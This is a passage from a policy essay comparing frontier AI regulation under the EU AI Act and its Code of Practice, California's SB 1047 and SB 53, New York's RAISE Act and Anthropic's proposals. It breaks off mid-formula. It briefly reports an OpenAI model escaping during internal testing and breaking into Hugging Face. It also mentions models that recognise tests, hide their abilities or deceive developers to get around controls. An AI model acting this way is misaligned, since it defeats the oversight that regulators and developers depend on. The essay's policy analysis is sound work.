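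Their example of food safety shows how such a rule works. American meat inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot reveal most bacteria. Since the 1990s, processors have had to map each stage of production, find the points where they can control contamination, and set a limit at each point. They must also monitor the limits, correct any breach and keep records. Inspectors can read the resulting plan, but they can also take their own samples to check it without relying on the processor.

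There is some evidence that planning rules reduce harm. In a 2007 study, the economist Lori Bennear compared factories in 14 American states that required pollution prevention planning with factories elsewhere. *Leashes, not guardrails*, by Coglianese and Crum, cites the study as showing that toxic pollution fell in states with such laws. It also cites a study that linked food safety planning to fewer illnesses. Bennear's result is notable because the laws required factories to make plans but not to cut pollution. But the factories reported their own releases, and states that adopt such laws may differ from others in ways that also reduce pollution.

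Both studies also concern harms that happen often and can be counted. If a factory's plan is worthless, its releases stay high and someone can notice within a year or two. The Nimrod, by contrast, flew for 18 months after its safety case was complete, and nothing in its record showed that the safety case was wrong until the aircraft caught fire.

### The case for applying this style to AI

Coglianese and Crum argued in 2025 that AI meets the conditions for management-based rules because models have too many uses, and change too quickly, for a regulator to specify safe designs in advance. A ban on using race as an input, for example, would not stop a model from discriminating by postcode. They compare fixed rules to guardrails along a road and prefer rules that work like a leash, which lets a dog explore while its owner holds the other end.

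Under Coglianese and Crum's proposal, developers would identify possible harms, write procedures to reduce them, test the results and keep revising the plan. Regulators might see the documents and training information, and outside auditors could review them. Coglianese and Crum suggest that such a review might have prevented a self-driving Uber test car from killing a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, if it had led the company to test more at night. They would still allow some specific rules where the right response is clear, such as requiring chatbots to offer a crisis line to users who ask about harming themselves.

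The proposal depends on continuing oversight. Coglianese and Crum warn that without it firms will "go through the motions", and they accept that regulators must still work out who will audit developers and what information auditors will see. The Nimrod case shows how much those details matter. The manufacturer had deep technical knowledge, the customer had strong reasons to care about safety, and an independent adviser was paid to take part. Yet the manufacturer kept quiet about how many hazards it had left open, and neither the customer nor the adviser read its reports properly.

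### Rule style or weak oversight

Sorting the cases by the style of the rules and the strength of oversight helps to separate the two explanations:

| | Weak oversight | Stronger oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Detailed rules** | Piper Alpha; drilling at Macondo | American nuclear plants |
| **Plans and safety cases** | Nimrod; American spill plans; Montara | British platforms since the 1990s |

The failures are all on the left side of the table, where oversight was weak, and they occurred under both styles of rule. Weak oversight therefore explains box-ticking better than detailed rules do. The pattern is less clear than it looks in the table, because investigators nearly always find after a disaster that someone should have checked more carefully. British platforms also had leaks and poor maintenance under the stronger regulator.

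The style of rule still matters because it determines how much an inspector needs to know. Almost anyone can test a sprinkler by turning on the water. To judge a safety case, a regulator needs staff who understand the hazards about as well as the people who wrote it, and who have time to read it. Replacing detailed rules with safety cases therefore further weakens a weak regulator, unless its budget grows as HSE's did.

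An AI regulator with few experts therefore has reason to keep some requirements that it can test directly. Its staff could stage an incident and check whether a developer's monitoring raised an alert within 30 minutes. Spotting the flaw in a long argument that a model has no dangerous aims would be much harder, particularly if the developer's engineers already believed the conclusion.

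## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's rules for frontier AI are the most detailed in force. Most of the detail is outside the law itself, in documents that different bodies write and revise at different speeds. The EU expects AI developers to argue that their models are safe enough, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the EU gained the power to enforce this in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Britain planned to quadruple the staff who would read such arguments when it introduced safety cases for the offshore industry.

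### Three layers of rules

The AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models. The main test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act states these duties briefly and mostly as principles.

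The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice spells out how developers can meet the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Developers don't have to sign the Code. For those that do, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow it. Under *Article 55* of the Act, a developer that follows neither the Code nor a recognised standard must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

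Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to form the third layer. Developers who follow these technical standards are presumed to comply. None yet exists for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 53* lets developers rely on the Code only until such a standard appears, and the same limit applies to the duties for systemic risk.

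| Layer | Legal force | Who changes it | Time taken so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Binding | The European Parliament and national governments, on a proposal from the Commission | Over three years for the original, about eight months for the 2026 amendments |
| Code of Practice | Voluntary, but guides enforcement | Outside experts draft it; the Commission and national representatives assess it | About nine months to draft |
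| Harmonised standards | Voluntary, with a presumption of compliance | The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC | Over three years for high-risk systems, and still unfinished |

The Commission can make some changes to the Act faster. It can adjust the compute threshold and the lists of required documentation, unless Parliament or the governments object.

The standards take the longest to write, and they will carry more legal weight than the Code they replace. If an old method becomes entrenched in EU law, it will most likely be through the standards.

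### Model evaluation in each layer

The Act requires developers to evaluate models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. These two requirements are in tension because a protocol has to stay the same for a while to become standardised, but the state of the art in testing changes within months.

The Code's standard for model evaluations changes as techniques improve. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology "that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as what developers accept as best at the time. Once most developers adopt a new technique, it becomes best practice, and the state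 of the art is then whatever goes beyond it. A developer that kept running its 2025 tests could therefore fall out of compliance even if the Code were never amended.

The Code names several kinds of test, including question sets, red-teaming and trials with human participants, but only as examples. Whatever the test, it must give accurate results, predict how the model behaves outside the test and be reproducible by others. Elicitation must at least match what likely attackers could do, and testers must minimise the chance that the model hides its abilities. These requirements are almost the same as the evaluation duty that passed the backtest of 2023 rules.

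A developer must also update its report on a model if new developments "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods" and so undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. New science did not trigger a similar duty to update OSHA's chemical limits.

Drafting of the Code began in September 2024, so by December 2026 it reflected practice from about two years earlier. If it had named a test that stays useful for a year, that test would have been about two generations out of date. One of the Code's few numbers on testing is its suggestion that 20 working days are enough for most evaluations, and developers can take longer.

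However, someone must decide what counts as the forefront. Because models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, no developer can fully meet the Code's standard, and the regulator has to judge how close each one has come. A harmonised standard could make this judgement easier by specifying a test protocol, but developers would then have a legal reason to keep using that protocol after it stopped being informative.

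### What the Code fixes

The table classifies the main duties in the safety and security chapter.

| Duty | Style | What the text fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Write, follow and update a safety framework | Management-based | A review at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and a log of changes |
| Identify and analyse risks | Management-based | Four risks everyone must cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
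| Decide whether risks are acceptable | Management-based | Measurable risk tiers, which the developer defines |
| Evaluate the model | Principles-based | "At least state-of-the-art" methods, usually with outside evaluators |
| Add safeguards | Principles-based | "Appropriate" safeguards, with examples |
| Protect the model from theft | Mostly prescriptive | Listed measures, such as multi-factor authentication |
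| Assign responsibility for risk | Management-based | Four roles, from oversight to audit |
| Report serious incidents | Prescriptive | First reports within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The prescriptive rules mostly cover matters that change slowly, while the duties on evaluations and safeguards are broad. Schuett and colleagues recommended nearly the same division, partly because Markus Anderljung, one of Schuett's coauthors, helped lead the drafting of the Code.

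Unlike a purely performance-based rule, none of the duties sets a measurable limit on harm. The security goal comes closest, requiring a developer to protect its models against attackers including outsiders comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The definition does not make clear whether those professionals can use AI, which increasingly affects how much protection a developer needs.

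The EU could have taken a more prescriptive approach. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes a recommended Chinese standard from 2025 that covers 31 categories of risk and sets numerical thresholds for evaluations. The standard mainly concerns content and conventional security, where such thresholds are easier to write than for loss of control.

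### Alternatives and exemptions

A developer may replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective. One listed measure is to store encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a type of security chip, to stop unauthorised people from reading a model's weights in storage or transit. A developer with a better place for the keys may use it, but must justify the choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The innovator therefore bears the burden of proof, as with the equivalency clauses that Coglianese and colleagues described. But the Code states the objective beside each method, so the developer and the AI Office both know what the alternative must achieve.

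The preamble also recognises that developers may find more efficient methods that are at least as safe, and that these deserve to be adopted more widely. American agencies were not similarly free to replace a validated encryption module.

Another provision saves developers from repeating work. Suppose a company has fully assessed a model and wants to release a smaller version of it. It may treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if three conditions hold:

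- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- It knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The company can then skip outside evaluation of that risk. This exemption is sensible, as Anthropic's early testing schedule showed, but it rarely helps with a new frontier model, which is usually more capable than the last.

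The exemption could still let developers rely on an old safety judgment. A model that was already on the market when the Code came out can serve as the safe reference without a full assessment under the Code, provided the developer knows its characteristics well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, and some tests of dangerous capabilities stop being useful in less time than that.

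The safety chapter sets no date for its revision. Article 56 of the Act leaves it to the AI Office to encourage reviews as appropriate, and in September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still offered the July 2025 text.

The Commission has instead added detail through interpretation. In October it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of who inside a company should manage systemic risk, with a detailed checklist. The Code already presumes that a company has met its duty to allocate this responsibility if it follows a set pattern, which includes a senior risk officer with no responsibility for research or products. A checklist is quicker to issue than a new Code, but auditors can go on using one long after it is outdated, as they did with password expiry.

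### How developers responded

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, while Meta announced that it would not, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's September 2026 page lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No major Chinese developer is listed.

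Much of the safety chapter described what companies were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the chapter's third draft with companies' published documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures. These passages show that a practice had a precedent, but they don't show that every company followed it well.

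The Code seems to have broadened some frameworks. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In May 2026, to address the Code and Californian law, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that covers harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework two months after the Code came out, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

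OpenAI continued to base its safety work on the Preparedness Framework and presented the new document as an explanation of how that work fits the law. The Code therefore did not stop OpenAI from going beyond its requirements or from starting to rewrite the older framework in August. But when a company keeps one document for regulators and another for its engineers, the two can become inconsistent. Few of the people working on the Nimrod aircraft knew about its safety case.

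METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how much the Code leaves developers to decide. METR wrote it for an imaginary developer and, in a November version, marked which parts came from the Code. In August 2025, its sample danger level for hacking was a model that could solve half of the problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR noted that the Code did not prescribe this level. A year later, OpenAI's Astra had very probably passed it. The Code allows for such progress by requiring at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached, so a developer whose model passes the highest tier has to define another.

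The clearest candidate for lock-in is the Code's requirement that each developer describe, in its framework, the safeguards it would need at each tier. Anthropic signed the Code in 2025 and has since dropped its lists of such safeguards from its own policy, but it must still describe them to the AI Office. The description only has to be "high-level", and Anthropic can also use its newer approach, so the requirement probably just adds some paperwork.

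The Code also allows a developer to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, with no exception for when competitors take fewer precautions. Anthropic once made this promise but gave it up. How strict the rule is depends on how each developer defines acceptable risk.

### Too detailed or too loose

Meta argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI said that parts of the EU's rules would harm innovation, although it accepted the safety chapter. OpenAI signed the whole Code, but its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) calls for rules that remain "flexible enough to adapt".

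The complaint about detail is partly justified when it concerns paperwork. Developers must give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, update reports on their leading models every six months in most cases, and keep certain records for ten years. These requirements take staff time but do not tie developers to outdated tests. The complaint about uncertainty is stronger, because developers cannot know in advance whether the AI Office will consider their methods state of the art.

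Other critics have said that the Act as a whole reflects outdated thinking. A 2024 article in City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argued that the Act's approach dated from before ChatGPT. But the article called the special scrutiny of the most advanced models the law's "most reasonable and well-targeted provision".

The opposite objection is that developers largely write their own duties. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil society groups and several researchers told EU leaders in a November 2026 open letter that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check claims about evaluation results and computing power. METR's example framework illustrates the concern, because METR drew it mainly from the Code but did not believe it would reduce risks to acceptable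 levels. However, METR also did not consider it state of the art, so the AI Office could reject a framework like it.

This second objection is more serious for safety. The Code lets a developer set a tier too high and then show that its model falls below it, much as German banks lowered the risk estimates that determined how much capital they had to hold. Outside evaluators make this harder, but the developer selects them. The Code allows the AI Office to challenge the result, but this will help only if the office has the staff and the will to do so.

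### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for developers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

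The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

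Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The Code asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. That deadline was still suitable, but the Commission had no power to impose fines when the break-in happened.

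The timing of evaluations is a more substantive problem. The Code requires a full risk assessment before a developer puts a model on the market. During development, it requires continuous assessment, but the evaluations need not meet its full testing standard. OpenAI's model escaped during internal testing, when the Code's most demanding evaluations may not yet have been due. The Code's broad duty covers this danger, but its detailed procedure still focuses on release.

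### Standards that arrived too late

The Code came out about two months late, three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. The standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, have taken far longer. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, but the two standards bodies missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because companies had no finished standards to follow.

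Parliament and the governments agreed to a delay. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the rules for certain high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for systems built into regulated products from August 2028 instead of August 2027. The missing standards were only part of the reason. Andrews noted in 2025 that companies had criticised the EU's digital rules as too burdensome and that the Commission was already considering revisions.

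National governments were also late. They had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, but only eight had done so by March 2026. In November 2026 the Commission was still consulting on how it would run its own cases against AI systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

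The EU kept detailed methods out of the law so that experts could write and update them separately. This avoided locking an outdated test into the Act, but it made the law's start depend on standards bodies that work by consensus and had little reason to hurry. Companies could legally have complied without standards by showing in some other way that they met the Act's requirements, but lawmakers chose to wait because companies wanted certainty about what would count. Until December 2027, a job applicant rejected by an AI system can still invoke discrimination and data protection law, but the employer's supplier does not have to meet the Act's testing requirements for that system.

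## US frontier AI laws and proposals, 2024 to 2026

Unlike the EU, California and New York let developers decide most of the details. Developers' main duty is to publish a safety framework and follow it. California's first bill would have required more, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought it could not keep up with the technology.

### What SB 1047 required

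The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

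The bill did not name any specific tests. Developers would have chosen their own testing procedures, recorded the results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and reviewed their protocols every year. They would also have had a duty to take reasonable care. When deciding whether a developer had met that duty, a court could have compared the developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models, so the duty would have become stricter as the industry improved.

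The bill was more prescriptive in requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and be able to shut down their models. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the privacy think tank FPF. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot switch off other people's copies, but the final text covered only training and the copies that the developer controlled. It also didn't specify how developers should shut a model down, so the requirement was unlikely to go out of date.

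In a July 2024 letter to the legislature, Anthropic made the lock-in argument against an earlier draft of the bill. It said the industry was still working out best practices and asked lawmakers to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of deciding how companies should prevent them. After amendments narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill mainly on other grounds. In an August letter, it argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models and that a state law could drive companies out of California. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, publicly supported the bill.

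### Why Newsom vetoed it

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote, "Adaptability is critical." His main objection was that the bill covered models based on their cost and computation, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security.

Some evidence supports Newsom's point about small models. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released early versions of its o1 models, which use extra computation while answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that the small version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

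The bill would have required a state agency to revise the compute threshold every year from 2027. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million minimum training cost, which the bill adjusted only for inflation. A dangerous model trained from scratch for $20 million would have stayed outside the law until the legislature amended it.

Newsom's concern about adaptability applies much less to the bill's testing rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mainly required developers to publish and follow safety protocols of their own choosing. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, objected in a California Senate District 11 press release that voluntary commitments are not enforceable and that the veto left developers with no binding federal or state restrictions.

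### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom appointed a group of experts after the veto, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework.

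The framework must explain the developer's approach to ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment and security, but the law does not specify what that approach should be. Developers must review their frameworks every year and can change them at any time, as long as they publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for legislators, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

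*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Legislators removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped the shutdown requirement in stages. The committee's July analysis proposed that developers only disclose whether they could shut a model down, and the law's final list of framework topics does not mention shutdown.

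New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version banned the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", which is nearly the opposite of the lock-in argument. Amendments in March 2026 replaced the text with language close to that of California's law. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

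New York still went further than California in two respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and New York's financial regulator can write rules to implement the law "as needed" (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

The table compares these texts with a proposal that Anthropic published in June 2026.

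| | SB 1047 (never in force) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the developer's tests | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Outside review | Yearly audit | None required | None required | At least one independent evaluator |
| Power to stop a dangerous release | Yes | No | No | Yes, with several options for its form |
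| Who keeps the compute threshold current | A state agency | The legislature | The legislature | An agency reviews it every year |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Rises with global revenue |

For a model that used $1 billion of computing, the maximum fine for a first offence under SB 1047 would have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. But SB 1047's fine would have applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

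### How a weak framework can comply

Most of the lock-in argument does not apply to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Neither law names a test that could become outdated, and developers can adopt better methods as soon as they find them. Neither law gives legal credit only to existing techniques, which would reduce the reward for researching new ones. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

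The laws do much less to prevent box-ticking. A developer with poor tests complies if it describes them, runs them and does not mislead anyone about the results. Stelling and colleagues gave the median company framework a score of 18%, and SB 53 sets no minimum score. A developer can also weaken its framework. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, and it required the company only to publish and explain the change.

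SB 53 may discourage developers from making precise promises, because they can be penalized for failing to follow their published frameworks. Anthropic once finished a round of evaluations three days late under its old testing schedule. A developer that did this now could be fined up to $1 million, whereas one that had promised only to test "regularly" would not be. The law also forbids false statements about compliance, but a vague framework contains few specific commitments for a developer to misstate.

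ARI wants a federal law that lets agencies set and enforce formal standards for companies, including minimum safety measures. It also argues that SB 53 "lacks updateability". California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. SB 53's compute threshold is therefore harder to update than SB 1047's, although Newsom had rejected SB 1047 for lack of adaptability. Lawmakers made the law more flexible by removing detailed duties, but they also removed the power to revise it.

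New York's regulator can write more detailed rules, which could set a minimum standard for frameworks but could also lock in a testing method. Its cybersecurity rules for financial companies took effect in 2017, and it did not substantially revise them until late 2023. An AI test adopted in 2027 and left unchanged for that long would be far out of date.

### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes the dilemma that SB 53 tries to ease. If governments regulate AI too soon, they may entrench ineffective policies, but if they wait, they may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime by having companies choose and disclose their safety practices and having government bodies check what they disclose.

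According to the report, published in November 2026, some risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented. Models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases. These incidents strengthen the case against waiting, but they do not show that publishing frameworks makes models safer. Several contributors have new ties to the subject. One writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the state office that receives California's incident reports.

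Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, but the state's law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. OpenAI's model caused no reported injuries when it broke into Hugging Face. A similar break-in would count only in limited circumstances, such as if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Even a durable duty to report incidents depends on which incidents the drafters include.

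States have begun to add the outside checks that SB 53 lacks. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Illinois passed a law in 2026 requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers. California passed laws to develop standards for AI auditors and to ban unregistered companies from offering audits, and Virginia asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. A developer with a poor framework can still pass an audit that only checks whether it followed that framework. If California's standards specify how auditors should judge a framework's quality, those standards could become outdated too.

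### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of the problem with thresholds by regulating companies rather than models. Under their sample wording, a law would apply to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced, general-purpose AI, whatever the size of their models. They expect the companies at the frontier to change much more slowly than the models, and think legislators could follow those changes more easily.

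Training compute is also becoming harder to count. A developer may use one model to produce training data for another, or restart a failed training run from an earlier point. Lawmakers who set a compute threshold have to specify whether all that computation counts, and developers have a reason to choose the interpretation that keeps them below the threshold. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would have a worse flaw, because developers could escape regulation by not testing for those capabilities.

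Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI is more like banking than drugs in how risks arise. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. But a failure inside a bank can make a previously safe financial product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Rules about the properties of individual AI models would miss similar failures inside a developer, such as letting a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm or not noticing that an employee was sabotaging its safety systems.

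A spending threshold has a weakness of its own, which is that it follows the frontier and not the level of danger. If all costs fell threefold a year, as fast as computing efficiency improves in Anthropic's illustration, another company could match the results of a $1 billion programme three years later for:

$1 billion ÷ 3^3 ≈ $37 million

That company would fall well outside the law's scope, even if its model were as dangerous as the one that had worried legislators. Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave open what covered companies should have to do. Their threshold is less likely to go out of date, but a law could adopt it and still require an obsolete test.

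### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic's proposals kept the lock-in argument's premise that AI changes quickly, but came to a different conclusion about regulation. In July 2025 Anthropic opposed rigid government standards, and that year it supported SB 53. At that point, it gave rapid change as a reason to keep the law light. By June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* treated rapid change as a reason for government to do more, and said that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient" because AI was advancing so quickly.

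In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed mandatory testing for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. The requirement would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Developers would publish a risk report every six months, or more often if progress sped up.

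Anthropic's proposal still left the test methods open. A developer would have to describe its evaluations and the standards it relied on, but the law would not specify either. Anthropic still objected to fixed methods but no longer held that this objection ruled out compulsory testing. Under the proposal, compliance would also not protect a developer from other legal claims. Developers would therefore keep a reason to exceed the required minimum, which a legal shield would weaken.

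Independent evaluators would examine the developer's models and unredacted reports, then publish their own assessments. Anthropic acknowledged that companies might shop for a lenient evaluator, a temptation like the one that led banks to understate risk in their models. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, randomly assign the best ones to developers.

The most important new element was a power to block or deter dangerous releases, which Anthropic proposed in several versions. In one, an agency could act directly against specified violations, including the release of a model that the developer or an independent evaluator had found to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In another, the agency would have to go to court. Anthropic also suggested barring the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. This would limit abuse of the power but make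 the agency dependent on other people's methods. If the developer and the evaluator both used an outdated test and found no serious risk, the agency could not step in, even if it had a better test.

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

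These were among the milder options in the June proposal, but the bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic had said in June that Congress should override state laws only if the federal law was at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. It responded to the criticism by calling the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promising to rewrite it. The critics complained that the bill gave government too little power, not that it would freeze outdated tests.

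OpenAI has put more emphasis on avoiding conflicting rules. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, it proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would spare companies duplicate work, but California's requirements would be only as current as the code or agreement they relied on. SB 53 includes a narrower version of the idea, under which the state may let developers follow a federal standard instead of its own incident-reporting rules if the federal standard is at least about as strict.

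### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and in December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

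Under the commitment, each company writes its own standards, so there may be six different sets. The White House has not announced what the standards must contain. A company could require continuous monitoring of its most capable models, or it could adopt its existing practices as its standards. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

Voluntary standards can lock in methods if others adopt them, as happened with password expiry. SB 53 could have this effect because it requires developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If the six companies settle on similar controls, auditors, insurers and courts could come to treat those controls as the normal level of care. A developer with a better method would then have to explain why it didn't follow them.

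For now, the standards are more likely to be too weak than too rigid, because each company can rewrite its own. That could change if Congress turned them into a federal law that overrode state laws. DWT notes that the Trump administration has called for a national framework to replace state laws on AI development and told federal agencies to challenge state laws it considers too burdensome. A weak federal law of this kind would be hard to correct, because states could not add stronger requirements while Congress decided whether to update it.

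## Writing rules that can be updated, and what that costs

California's legislature kept its AI law from becoming outdated by leaving out most of the detail. Lawmakers can also write detailed rules and arrange for someone to revise them. A long-running example is the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which prescribes materials and construction methods in great detail. Nearly every American state enforces the code, and ASME publishes a new edition every two years.

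### Exploding boilers and the code

Steam boilers exploded often after 1800, when engineers began to use high-pressure steam. Makers added valves that released excess pressure and lead plugs that melted if a boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, explains in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021) that engineers did not yet understand what happened inside a boiler.

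British factory owners made the lock-in argument at the time. In parliamentary inquiries that began in 1817, they said that required designs would quickly become obsolete and might hold back progress, according to Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*. Britain did not regulate factory boilers until 1902. France, by contrast, fixed the minimum thickness of a boiler's wall by formula in 1828:

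t = 0.018 × d × (n − 1) + 3

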